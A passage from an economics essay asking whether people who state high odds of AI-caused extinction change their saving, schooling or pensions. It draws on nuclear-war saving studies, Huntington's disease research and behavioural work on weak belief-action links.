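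Andrews and Farboodi do not choose between these explanations. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their use of "transformative AI" covers large effects on living standards as well as existential risk. The study is therefore better evidence that AI news affects bond prices than that bondholders have any particular view about extinction.

### Few traders, and no reward for being right

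Interest rates can reflect a belief about extinction only if people with money hold that belief and act on it. As an earlier section described, many households that trade shares have no expectation about returns until researchers ask. Professional bond investors think much harder about inflation, deficits and central banks, but an opinion about extinction does little to help them beat a rival fund over the next quarter. If most investors had never considered the danger, low rates in 2022 showed that few were acting on a fear of it, but not that they had examined the arguments and rejected them.

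Markets normally correct such neglect by rewarding people who know better, but nobody can collect on a correct forecast of extinction. Selling long-term bonds, like shorting shares, would pay off only if other investors became alarmed beforehand and pushed prices down, which for bonds means higher yields. Interest rates are a better guide to expectations of explosive growth, because investors who are right about growth will be alive to collect.

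Chow and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't depend on other investors, which is to borrow cheaply and spend the money now or use it to pay for AI safety work. But ordinary people can't borrow at the US government's rate, and the few who would want to could hardly affect the price of about $32 trillion of government debt. Chow and colleagues say that, as a crude approximation, asset prices reflect the wealth-weighted average of investors' views. If people with 1% of the wealth believed in a 7% yearly risk of existential catastrophe and everyone else believed in none, the interest rate would be about 0.08 percentage points higher. In November 2026, the 30-year yield fell by more than twice that in six trading days, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Even the 1% might have no effect if they planned only for the case in which humanity survives,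 as some pessimists do.

Anyone who bet on higher real rates in January 2023 has made money. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes its only payment at maturity loses about a third of its value when its yield rises from 1.6% to 2.95%. But the bet would have made money whether yields rose because of government deficits, data centres or fear of extinction, so its success doesn't show that investors have become more worried about AI.

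### What the rate implies for one person

Someone who puts the probability of extinction within ten years at 50% could take low interest rates as a reason to lower that estimate, to the extent that they think investors have studied the question. But low rates are not evidence that the person doesn't hold the estimate, because savers are offered much the same rate whatever they believe. Their beliefs affect how they respond to that rate.

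Rearranging the formula for the interest rate shows how each person's spending should change from year to year:

*g* = (*r* − ρ − λ) / γ.

If the real interest rate is 2.95%, ρ is 1% and γ is 2, a person who sees no danger of extinction should plan for their spending to grow by about 1% a year. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 50% over ten years, a hazard of 6.9% a year, should spend more now and plan for their spending to fall by about 2.5% a year. Both face the same interest rate, so an observer could learn something about their beliefs from how they spend and save, but not from the rate.

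## Saving, schooling and births among people who expect a shorter future

During the Cold War, many Americans told pollsters that they expected another world war within a few years, and most thought it would be nuclear. If the saving rule describes real people, Americans should have saved less when the danger seemed greater. Slemrod, whose model of saving under a nuclear threat appeared earlier, tested this with American data from 1948 to 1979.

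No pollster had asked the same question about war throughout those years, so Slemrod used the clock that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* prints on its editorial page. The magazine's editorial board moves the hands closer to midnight when it thinks the danger of nuclear war has grown. The board set the clock at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union developed the hydrogen bomb. The clock stood at twelve minutes in the mid-1960s and again from 1972 to 1974, when relations between the two countries were calmer.

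Slemrod measured saving by households and companies as a share of disposable income plus the profits that companies kept. This rate averaged 10.2%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically strayed from its average) of 1.1 percentage points. After he allowed for income, wealth and unemployment, a move in the Doomsday Clock from twelve minutes before midnight to two was associated with a saving rate about 1.7 points lower, which is a large difference relative to that standard deviation.

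In Slemrod's model, for saving to fall by 1.7 points, everyone's estimate of the chance of dying in a nuclear war within thirty years has to rise by about 5 percentage points if γ is 1, 9 if it is 2, or 22 if it is 5. The smaller increases are plausible given the polls. In the 1950s and 1960s, between 40% and 65% of Americans with an opinion expected a world war within five years, and 60–75% thought that hydrogen bombs would be dropped on the United States if one came. In 1963, 89% put their own chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50-50 or worse. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of war and a 50% chance of dying if it came would have put their risk of dying in it at 25%, more than twice Hubinger's figure for AI.

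### Thirty-two years but only eight changes

The Doomsday Clock changed only eight times in the 32 years that Slemrod studied. He argued that such a crude measure probably understates the effect, because it misses every rise and fall in fear between changes. But so few changes also mean that the study contains far fewer than 32 separate tests of the theory. Americans saved a lot in the mid-1960s, when the clock was far from midnight, and anything else that encouraged saving in those years would produce the same pattern.

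Slemrod checked for some of these other influences by adding the tax on company profits, the share of the economy spent on defence, and the share of adults aged 45 to 64, who save the most. Three of his four measures of the threat remained statistically significant. He also corrected for the tendency of saving to stay unusually high or low for several years in a row, which can make a chance pattern look meaningful. The estimates hardly changed, although one was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

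The theory did not fit the 1970s well, when the clock was further from midnight than in the 1950s but people saved no more. Slemrod suggested that war had become less likely but more deadly, so he built another index that combined the clock with the number of Soviet missiles and long-range bombers. This index fitted the saving data better. At 1979 weapon levels, moving the clock from nine minutes to four went with a fall of 3.9 points in the saving rate, compared with 0.8 points when he used the clock alone. However, the Soviet arsenal grew enormously between 1948 and 1979, so the index could partly reflect other things that changed steadily over that period.

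In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Slemrod added a measure based on how much the press wrote about nuclear war, and again found that saving fell as the threat rose. He did not regard either set of tests as conclusive. Other economists, using different definitions of saving, also found that fear of nuclear war had reduced saving in the postwar United States, but they studied the same country over roughly the same years.

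### Fear and saving in twenty countries

Comparing countries avoids relying on a few changes in the Doomsday Clock. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) used Gallup polls that asked people to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 to 10. It compared 20 wealthy countries by the share of people who answered 5 or more and the average private saving rate in 1981–84.

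A country where this share was 10 percentage points higher had a saving rate about 2.5 points lower, before accounting for other factors. The difference grew to 4.1 points when Slemrod controlled for income growth, the proportions of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions, and how many older men still worked. It stayed about the same when he left out the United States, and remained significant when he added national income or military spending. Slemrod (1990), the published version of the study, reports the same 4.1 points for nineteen countries.

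An effect that large is hard to explain only by the saving of people who became afraid. Suppose the share of people expecting war rises by 10 points, and the newly frightened people earn a tenth of the country's income. The average saving rate in these countries was about 15%, so if those people stopped saving, the national rate would fall by only 1.5 points. For it to fall by 4.1 points, they would have to spend 26% more than they earned. The estimate makes more sense if a rise in the share of frightened people indicates that everyone in the country has become somewhat more afraid. Even then, in Slemrod's model, the average person's estimate of the thirty-year risk would have to rise by about 20 percentage points to produce that fall if γ is 2.

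The result also depends on how the countries are weighted. Slemrod gave more weight to countries with more people, reasoning that their averages are more reliable. When he weighted every country equally, the estimated effect dropped to 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Equal weighting gave Luxembourg, where people saved over 30% of their income, as much influence on the result as the United States.

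When Slemrod left out the fear of war, his standard factors explained little about why saving differed between countries, and none was statistically significant. An earlier study of twelve countries had found all of them important. Most of them moved in the expected direction once he added fear, which he found encouraging. But estimating the effects of six factors from twenty countries leaves a lot to chance, and results that change so much between studies are a weak basis for measuring the effect of fear as well.

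### America, Japan and the wording of polls

In 1986, 49% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, compared with 15% of Japanese, and Japan's saving rate in the early 1980s was about twice America's. This seems to fit the theory, but the two countries also differed in household access to credit, home prices, past income growth and state support in old age. Each of these could explain part of the gap in saving, regardless of any fear of war.

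The polls may not measure the same belief in both places. Slemrod acknowledged that "world war" is difficult to translate precisely, and that people in some countries may have had a less destructive war in mind. Even within one language, small changes in wording can have large effects. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, studied about 200 results from American polls about the likelihood of war. In the mid-1940s, one pollster asked whether there would probably be another big war in the next 25 to 30 years or whether there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people expected war when asked this way than when pollsters simply asked whether there would be one within ten years. In late 1959, when people chose from a list of events that might happen in the next 20 years, fewer picked an atomic war between America and Russia than predicted a world war within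 five years in ordinary polls.

Mueller concluded that such polls cannot measure precisely how many people really believed war was imminent. They can still show whether expectations rose or fell, as long as the wording stays the same. The imprecision is a bigger problem when comparing countries than when comparing years.

A comparison over time does not support the 4.1-point estimate. Gallup found that the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the cross-country estimate also applied to changes within a country, this 23-point fall should have raised the saving rate by more than nine percentage points, roughly doubling it. Instead, Americans saved a slightly smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Other changes in the 1980s may have discouraged saving, but their effect would have had to be very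 large to cancel that rise. In an unpublished 1985 study summarised by Slemrod, Russett and Lackey also compared national saving with fear of war in several advanced countries and found no consistent relationship.

### People who feared war more

Surveys of individuals within one country provide better evidence than comparisons between countries, because everyone surveyed faces the same national tax system, state pension and interest rates. Russett and Lackey found no link between fear of nuclear war and saving when they compared countries. But in an American election survey, they found that among people who saved anything, those who feared nuclear war more saved less.

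*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than running them down. Their saving had also changed less favourably, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. These links remained after the study controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences between respondents.

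This is the strongest of the nuclear studies, but it does not prove that fear caused the difference. Mueller found that people's expectations of war were connected with their views on other matters, so someone who expects a war may also expect to lose a job or see prices soar. Survey questions can only partly separate these kinds of pessimism. Failing to save might also lead people to expect a catastrophe, because they may find it comforting to believe they won't reach old age and need the money.

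Together, the studies make it fairly likely that fear of nuclear war led some Americans to save less, but they do not establish how much less. Some of the people studied also expected to survive such a war, perhaps in a ruined country where stored food would be worth more than money in the bank, so they might have had reason to save less money but still prepare in other ways.

### Daniel Ellsberg's pension

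Some people who worked on nuclear strategy acted on a belief that they would die young. Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US military, in the late 1950s. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* on why he and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, turned down RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. Both were in their late twenties, and neither believed they "had a chance of collecting on it".

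If RAND's terms were as good as the full employer match in the earlier example, joining its pension plan would have been worthwhile at any risk of catastrophe below 60%, so refusing would imply that Ellsberg thought catastrophe was likely. But he described the decision in a book published almost sixty years later, and many people in their twenties neglect pensions without thinking about nuclear war.

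Ellsberg lived to be 92. He and his colleagues had also overestimated the immediate danger. American intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground, but a new estimate in 1961 put the number at four.

Ellsberg remained pessimistic, calling human survival "unlikely, very unlikely" in an interview at 87 (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*). Yet he was having all his files digitised, which is useful mainly to people in the future. He explained that he acted as if humanity had a chance because nobody could prove that it had none. According to the essay on Ellsberg, people worried about AI talk about pensions as the young men at RAND did, but it gives no figures for how many have refused one.

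### Schooling when a disease will shorten life

Fear of war varies with personality and politics, so its effects are hard to isolate. Huntington's disease allows a cleaner comparison. A person with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes this brain disorder. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50 and include involuntary movements, cognitive decline and psychiatric problems. There is no cure, and people die about 20 years after the first symptoms.

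*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people born with the same risk of Huntington's disease, some of whom had inherited the gene that causes it. Since chance decides who inherits the gene, the two groups should on average have similar families and opportunities. Those with the gene completed less education and less job training. A life expectancy 10% shorter went with college attendance about 10% lower (an elasticity of about 1.0). At that rate, a group that would normally send 60% of its members to college would send about 45% if they expected their lives to be a quarter shorter.

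The disease itself could explain some of this. Most students are too young to have obvious symptoms, but slight early changes in mood or thinking might make studying harder before anyone notices them. Growing up with a sick parent can also disrupt schooling, though this affects people with and without the gene. The comparison is still much better evidence of cause and effect than the nuclear studies, and the result matches the prediction of the earlier break-even rule for long training.

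The effect of Huntington's on working life can be roughly compared with that of a risk of extinction. Healthy life with Huntington's lasts until about 50, so someone who graduates at 22 can expect about 28 years of work, compared with 43 for someone who retires at 65. A healthy graduate who puts the chance of extinction soon after graduation at 35% also expects about 28 years on average. If students cared only about this average, both prospects should deter them from college equally. But people who learn they have the gene lose those years for certain, while the healthy graduate will probably lose none. A different study of Huntington's families suggests that this difference in certainty matters a great deal.

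### Uncertain people who plan as if they were safe

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada. None had taken the genetic test when they joined. From 1999 to 2010, researchers interviewed them roughly every nine months, asked them to estimate their chance of carrying the gene, and recorded events such as marriages, births and retirement. Clinicians also looked for signs of the disease but did not share their conclusions.

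People who reported knowing that they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were certain that they did not, after allowing for age and sex. Allowing for symptoms did not change the results, so the difference was not simply due to people becoming too ill to work. People who were uncertain whether they carried the gene retired at the same rate as those certain they were free of it, although some would have retired early if they had acted on their probabilities. The rate was the same even for uncertain people whose symptoms pointed to a 90% or greater chance of having the disease. Uncertain people's decisions on saving, marriage and children followed much the same pattern.

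One person can reasonably carry on as normal at a 50% risk, since early retirement may only be worthwhile above, say, 70%. But this threshold should vary from person to person, and a large group should include some people who would stop work at 40% or 50%. It is therefore hard to explain the result by saying that everyone correctly judged the risk too low to matter.

Their stated probabilities were also too optimistic. Untested people whose signs made clinicians more than 99% confident that they had the disease put their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying the gene. Fewer than 10% took the test during the study, although it is perfectly accurate and costs at most a few hundred dollars.

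Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a healthy future. Believing in that future leads them to plan worse, and a test would make the belief impossible to keep up. Many people value the comfort of the belief more than better plans, so in the model they are not making a mistake by avoiding the test. They estimate that a completely free test would raise the testing rate only from 5% to 10%.

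The participants were not a random sample, because they had agreed to regular examinations and had not already taken the test. People who wanted to plan their lives around the result might have taken it before the study began, and so been excluded. But few people at risk take the test anywhere, so their exclusion is unlikely to change the findings much.

The contrast between certain and uncertain people helps in judging those who state high risks of AI catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and plans for a full lifespan is behaving as most of the uncertain people did about a disease they had seen in their own families. Harold Camping's followers, who turned down hundreds of dollars payable after the expected Rapture, mostly described themselves as certain. Their behavior does not imply that someone half as confident would react half as strongly.

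### What a dying person can still leave behind

A person's own death and the extinction of humanity call for different plans, even if they are equally likely. Someone with Huntington's disease can still save for heirs, and can rely on courts to carry out a will and on a pension fund to support a surviving partner, but these plans would be pointless if everyone died.

Huntington's also creates expenses that extinction does not. Patients need increasing care for many years and may spend the last of them in an institution. A person who expects to stop work at 50 and die at 60 has to pay for a decade without wages, and might sensibly save more in their thirties than a healthy colleague. Someone who expects everyone to die suddenly at that same date doesn't have this reason to save.

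People with the gene for Huntington's also have reasons to have fewer children that are unrelated to how long they themselves will live. Each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and the parent has a high chance of becoming ill while the children are young. A parent who expects extinction may worry about how long a child will live, but not about passing on the disease or leaving the child to grow up without a parent. The birth rate among people who know they have Huntington's is therefore a poor guide to how many children people would have if they expected the world to end.

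These differences suggest that certain extinction would reduce saving more than a certain early death does. Both studies of Huntington's also involved a danger that doctors can confirm with a blood test, and no such test exists for whether AI will kill everyone in 2040.

### Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI

Recent data link worry about AI to saving, but the worry is about jobs. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, 2026) uses a national survey of about 1,300 heads of household, carried out in December 2024 and repeated in December 2025. In the later survey, 21% of workers expected to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, up from 11% a year before.

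About a tenth of respondents in 2025 feared losing their own job to AI. Across the two surveys, workers with this fear were roughly 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall, after adjusting for income, demographics and whether it had already fallen the previous year. The link was strongest among men and among workers over 45, though some of these groups were small.

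The earlier example of a worker who expects to lose their wages would lead us to predict the opposite. The researchers suggest that worried workers may already have been short of money, or may have expected to lose their jobs very soon. In 2025, the cost of living mattered more than worry about AI. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, 35% expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who still could. After the researchers accounted for this, the estimated effect of worry about AI was slightly smaller and less certain.

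The result does not establish that people alarmed by AI have stopped planning for the future. The survey had no question about extinction, and a worker can be sure of losing a job to AI while thinking extinction impossible. The survey also measured what people expected to save, which may differ from what they later saved. It included only money that people planned to save "rather than invest or spend", so someone who moved money from a savings account into shares, perhaps to profit from AI, would have reported saving less.

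No published study appears to have asked people for their probability of extinction from AI and then compared their answers with how much they saved, how long they studied or whether they had children. The effect on saving would be difficult to detect. In the earlier worked example, a 10% risk lowers saving by one to three percentage points, depending on γ. If saving rates have a standard deviation of 20 points across households, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between people who accept a 10% risk and people who see none. They would need more than 6,000 in each group to detect a one-point difference.

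## Why choices respond weakly to stated probabilities

Economists have often recorded people's beliefs and choices together, though not for the risk of extinction. In most of these studies, people's choices vary with their beliefs, but much less than standard theory predicts. A person who states a 20% risk of extinction and changes nothing may therefore be behaving as people usually do.

Some of the best evidence comes from investors. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) surveyed customers of the investment company Vanguard every two months and matched their answers to what they owned. The 2020 revision covers 46,419 responses from people who held, on average, over half a million dollars at Vanguard. Investors who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year kept about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in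 shares.

In the standard model, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, the best fraction of a portfolio to hold in shares is

(expected return on shares − safe interest rate) / (γ × variance of the return).

Yearly returns on shares have had a standard deviation of about 20%, which gives a variance of 0.04. If risk aversion (γ) is 4, an extra percentage point of expected return should raise the shareholding by 1 / (4 × 0.04), or 6.25 points. If γ is 6, the increase should be 4.2 points. Giglio and colleagues measured a response about a ninth of the first figure and a sixth of the second. Caution alone can't explain this, because γ would have to be 36, and people that cautious would own hardly any shares.

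Laboratory games are a simpler test, since the researchers set the payoffs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, used 14 games in which two players each pick one of three options and their winnings depend on both picks. The players also stated how likely their opponent was to pick each option. In almost half of the games, players did not choose the option that would pay best on average given those probabilities, compared with two thirds for someone choosing at random. Players also seemed to think harder about their opponent's incentives when they stated probabilities than when they chose. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list seven such experiments, in which the main rates of choices consistent with players' stated probabilities ranged from 52% to 89%.

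Not everyone responds weakly. Camping's followers turned down money payable after the Rapture. But even a small weakening could hide the effect of a 20% risk on saving. Under the saving rule, that risk should lead the person with $100 to divide between two periods to cut their saving from $50 to $44 if γ is 1, or to $48 if γ is 3. If they responded only a ninth as much as the rule recommends, they would cut it by 20 to 60 cents, which is too little for any survey to detect. Nobody has measured whether the same fraction applies to extinction.

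### Errors in the stated number

People's choices can look unresponsive just because the numbers they state are inaccurate. Suppose half of a group have a credence of 10% and save $47, while the other half have a credence of 30% and save $41, which are the amounts the saving rule gives if γ is 1. Each extra 10 points of credence lowers saving by $3. But when a pollster asks, everyone states a number that is randomly 10 points too high or 10 points too low.

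| Stated probability | Credence | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $47 |
| 20% | half 10%, half 30% | $44 |
| 40% | 30% | $41 |

Each extra 10 points of stated probability now goes with a fall of only $1.50, half the true response, even though everyone has acted exactly as their credence requires.

Researchers can partly correct for such errors by measuring the same belief twice. Giglio and colleagues asked investors for their expected return and for the chance that the return would fall in each of five ranges, which gives a second estimate of the expected return. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.49. Using both raised the measured response from about 0.7 points to 1.2, still far below 4 or 6. In *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares*, Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues found that a similar correction doubled the measured links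 with expectations and attitudes to risk, but the links were still much weaker than theory predicts. These corrections can't remove an error that people make in the same direction both times.

Wolff and Folli suggest that such errors arise because people have a range of probabilities in mind and draw a new one each time they need one. In their main experiment, participants picked one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly chosen person from an earlier experiment had picked a different one. The best choice was therefore the box they thought that person was least likely to have picked, and participants chose it about 68% of the time. In another experiment, Wolff and Folli asked people for their probabilities again after seven seconds, with no new information, and people often gave different answers. Choices also matched stated beliefs less often when people were less certain of those beliefs.

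On this account, someone who says 20% and changes nothing may put the risk at 2% on most days. If a researcher asked on ten different days, the answers should vary, and their average should fit the person's plans better than any one answer. Random errors also go in both directions, so some people who say 2% should be acting as if they believed 20%. If nearly all the mismatches involve people who state a high probability but live as if the risk were low, random error cannot be the whole explanation.

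People may use a different probability when they make choices from the one they state. *Are Stated Expectations Actual Beliefs?* found that people's views of past growth in house prices predicted their property investments, even after controlling for their forecasts. Many said they relied more on past returns than on the forecast they had given in the survey. Someone might arrive at a 20% probability of catastrophe by thinking about arguments for AI risk, but choose a pension on the basis that no such catastrophe has happened before. A researcher could check this by asking people what they assumed about the future when they last set their pension contributions.

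### Doubt about the best choice

People can be sure of a probability and still not know what to do about it. In one experiment in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people how much a lottery ticket was worth to them, and then how certain they were that its true value to them was within a dollar or so of their answer. People expressed at least some doubt about more than 80% of their decisions.

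The more doubt people had, the less their valuations changed with the odds of winning. When people had no doubt, their typical valuation followed the odds almost exactly. Enke and Graeber explain this by supposing that people who can't work out the best answer start from an intermediate one and adjust it too little. They also made some of the problems harder, for example by presenting the odds as algebraic expressions, which increased people's doubt and made their answers even less responsive to the odds.

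People deciding how much to put into a pension probably start from what they or their colleagues already save. Suppose a saver calculates that a 20% risk calls for saving $44, but has little confidence in the calculation and gives it the same weight as the usual $50. The saver will put away $47, and a saver with even less confidence will stay closer to $50.

The effect also appears outside lotteries. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, ran about 30 experiments with 8,200 people, covering decisions such as saving, investing and how hard to work. In 93% of the experiments, people responded less to the facts they were given when they were less sure of their best choice. On average, the response shrank by a third as doubt rose from 0% to 50%. Raising the payments tenfold made no meaningful difference, so carelessness over small sums is probably not the reason.

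In *On the Decision-Relevance of Subjective Beliefs*, Yang (2023) asked 1,200 people to forecast the return on American shares and to divide money between a safe account and one that followed the stock market. Yang also asked what they would do if they knew the expected return, and how sure they were of that answer. The link between forecasts and investments was more than twice as strong among people who were surer. For some participants, Yang made the relationship between share returns and payoffs more complicated, which weakened the link between their forecasts and investments and made them less interested in seeing an expert forecast. Likewise, someone who has no idea what they would do differently if the probability of existential catastrophe were 40% rather than 5% has little reason to work out which is right.

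Doubt shrinks when the best choice is obvious. Enke and colleagues call such cases "simple points", and one example is deciding how hard to work for a wage of zero. Near-certainty of imminent extinction is another, since there is no reason to wait for money that will soon be worthless. This may partly explain why Camping's followers acted so consistently on their stated belief, and why people who knew they carried the gene for Huntington's disease retired early while people who were uncertain did not. A 20% risk over several decades does not make the best choice obvious.

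If a person who states 20% fails to act because they are unsure what to do, clear advice should help them act. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2021) reports that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. A researcher could give the person a savings plan designed for a 20% risk. They should be glad to adopt it if they had only been unsure what to do, but should think it unnecessary if their credence was really 2%.

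### Other beliefs that cancel the effect

A person may respond correctly to several beliefs whose effects cancel out. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults about investment returns, work, inflation and life expectancy, and found that beliefs on these subjects tend to move together. An investor who becomes optimistic about shares may have no reason to buy more of them if they also become optimistic about every other asset.

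Fear of AI can have offsetting effects of this kind. The person who has $100 now and expects to earn $60 later should save $20 if there is no risk of extinction, but only $11 at a 20% risk if γ is 1. If they also expect AI to reduce their later earnings to $44, they should again save $20. If γ is 3, a fall to about $54 is enough to bring their saving back to $20. A researcher who recorded only the 20% would see no response, while one who also asked about future wages would see that two responses had cancelled out. Comparing people who expect the same wages but state different risks of extinction would show whether the risk was affecting their saving.

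### Inertia and the cost of changing plans

Many people keep an old plan because changing it takes time or money. Giglio and colleagues found that changes in investors' expectations did not predict when they would trade. When investors did trade, they held about 0.6 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares for each percentage point that their expected return rose, compared with 0.2 among all investors. The portfolios of people who replaced at least 4% of their holdings a month were more than twice as responsive to their beliefs as the portfolios of people who replaced less than 0.5%.

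Taxes discourage trading, and the same investors' portfolios matched their beliefs slightly better in accounts where selling did not trigger a tax bill. Workplace pensions are especially slow to change. In an earlier study that Giglio and colleagues cite, 89% of workers whose employers had enrolled them automatically still had all their pension money in the default investment a year later.

Giglio and colleagues also looked at investors who faced the fewest of these obstacles. They traded often, logged in at least seven times a month, were extremely confident in their forecasts and used tax-advantaged accounts. These investors held about 3.6 points more in shares for each extra point of expected return, which is what the Merton model predicts if γ is about 7. The margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 6, so the result is encouraging for the model but far from conclusive.

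Using imaginary money also removes the obstacles. In *Beliefs and Portfolios*, Beutel and Weber (2025) found that people making a hypothetical choice between investments responded to their own forecasts about as strongly as the Merton model predicts. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the difficulty of changing real portfolios. But inertia is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because doubt still weakened the response of Yang's participants, who also had no old investments to sell.

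At a 20% risk, someone with $100 to divide between two periods loses little if inertia keeps them saving $50 instead of switching to the best plan. The loss is equivalent to a 0.6% cut in spending when γ is 1, or 0.2% when it is 3. For a household that spends $60,000 a year, that is roughly $125 to $370 a year, which some people would happily give up to avoid rethinking their finances. At a 90% risk, switching to the best plan would be worth as much as a 47% rise in spending when γ is 1, or 18% when it is 3. Inertia is therefore a believable explanation for Hubinger's choices but a poor one for those of the professor who said 99%.

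A new job or a house move can show whether inertia was the cause, because it forces people to decide again. If the person who states 20% has just never got round to changing an old pension, they should choose a lower contribution when a new employer asks them to pick one. If they deliberately choose the same contribution as before, inertia is not the reason. This test works better when the new employer has no default contribution, since people can accept a default without deciding anything.

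### Answers that express an attitude

Some people give an answer to show whose side they are on. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts that reflect well or badly on a president, such as whether the deficit rose under Bill Clinton. To test whether people believed their answers, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid some of them for being correct. The payments shrank the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another.

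Bullock and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people get some satisfaction from telling the truth and some from giving an answer that flatters their party. Paying for accuracy makes the truth more attractive. But people who have no idea what the truth is have no reason to change their answer, because the flattering one is as likely to win the money as any other. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore also paid some participants for admitting that they didn't know. In that group, the gap was about 80% smaller than among unpaid participants.

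Later studies have mostly found less insincerity. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies, in which attempts to make people answer more honestly or accurately removed about a quarter of the difference between the parties. Payments removed about a third. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) showed people true and false messages that were new to them. Linköping University's *Sincerely misled* reports that 66–78% of the partisan differences in that study remained when people were paid up to $1.50 a message for accuracy. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes another study suggesting that the parties' different views of the economy after the 2024 election may have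 been sincere.

Predictions with a date allow a test closer to the one Camping's followers took. After the 2020 election, many Republicans said that evidence of fraud would keep Donald Trump in power or return him to it. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, let people bet on whether he would be president on the predicted date. They concluded that about 80% of the Republicans who predicted in November 2020 that he would overturn the result were sincere, as were over 90% of those who predicted in July 2021 that he would be reinstated. But sincere people can be unsure, and only about half of the people who said that fraud had decided the election were confident, while the rest were giving their best guess.

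Someone who dislikes AI companies might likewise say 20% to condemn them while privately thinking that extinction is very unlikely, and so have no reason to change their plans. Researchers can't pay people for a correct forecast of extinction, but they can give them another way to express their dislike. Graham and Yair illustrate this with a restaurant that has good food and terrible service. Customers who can rate only the food may mark it down to punish the service, and will rate it more fairly if they can rate both. A pollster could therefore ask what people think of AI companies before asking for a probability. If the typical answer fell from 20% to 5%, much of the original number was probably protest. When Graham and Yair tried this method on claims of election fraud, people's answers hardly changed.

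### Risks that arouse little feeling

A person may sincerely believe in a 20% risk and know what to do about it, but feel no urge to act. Wiggins argues that this is because the danger is abstract and remote. He thinks investors make a similar mistake when they worry more about a bad few months in the market than about failing to stay invested for decades. He also thinks that quoting more probabilities will do little to change how people see AI, but that their view could change radically if they experienced a harmful event themselves, such as a long power cut or a serious data breach.

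He offers no data, but his prediction suggests a test. A power cut caused by AI would be weak evidence about extinction, so it should barely change a carefully considered estimate. If someone still said 20% afterwards but changed their plans, they had probably failed to act earlier because of a lack of feeling. The test would work less well for someone who had never thought hard about the number, because fear might raise their estimate too.

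Researchers could also ask what the person would do about a more vivid danger with the same probability and timing, such as a 20% risk of dying in a nuclear war. If they would save less because of the risk of war but not because of the risk from AI, they can evidently adjust their plans to a probability, and the difference must come from how they think or feel about the two dangers.

### Pressure to live normally

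People also hide their opinions to fit in. In Solomon Asch's psychology experiments, people often went along with a group's unanimous answer even when it was plainly wrong. *Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025), which models how opinions and actions spread through a group, points out that when people act against their private views, others can misjudge what the group thinks. In an office where everyone privately puts the risk at 20%, each person may see colleagues taking out mortgages and planning for retirement, and conclude that nobody else is worried enough to live differently.

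Social pressure should affect visible choices most. Friends and relatives notice when somebody leaves a good job or decides against having children, but few of them know how much that person pays into a pension. If conformity stops the person who states 20% from acting on it, they should save less while keeping up an ordinary life in public. If inertia is the cause, their pension saving should instead be among the last things to change, because automatic contributions continue unless someone stops them.

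Conformity can also produce behaviour that looks like strong belief. One of the posts cited earlier describes an organisation where nobody pays into a pension. A new employee there may decline to join the scheme because their colleagues have declined, whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% or 2%, or have no particular estimate.

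## Whether a probability that is not acted on is really believed

Suppose Maya, Tom and Ruth each sincerely say there is a 50% chance of human extinction before they are old. Each has $100 to divide between now and later. If their γ is 1, then by the saving rule they should save $50 at no risk and $33 at a 50% risk. Maya saves $33, Tom saves $47 and Ruth saves $50. Maya acts on what she says, as Camping's followers did. Tom resembles the investors whose portfolios moved only slightly with their forecasts, and Ruth resembles Bloom's professor, if he had really changed nothing.

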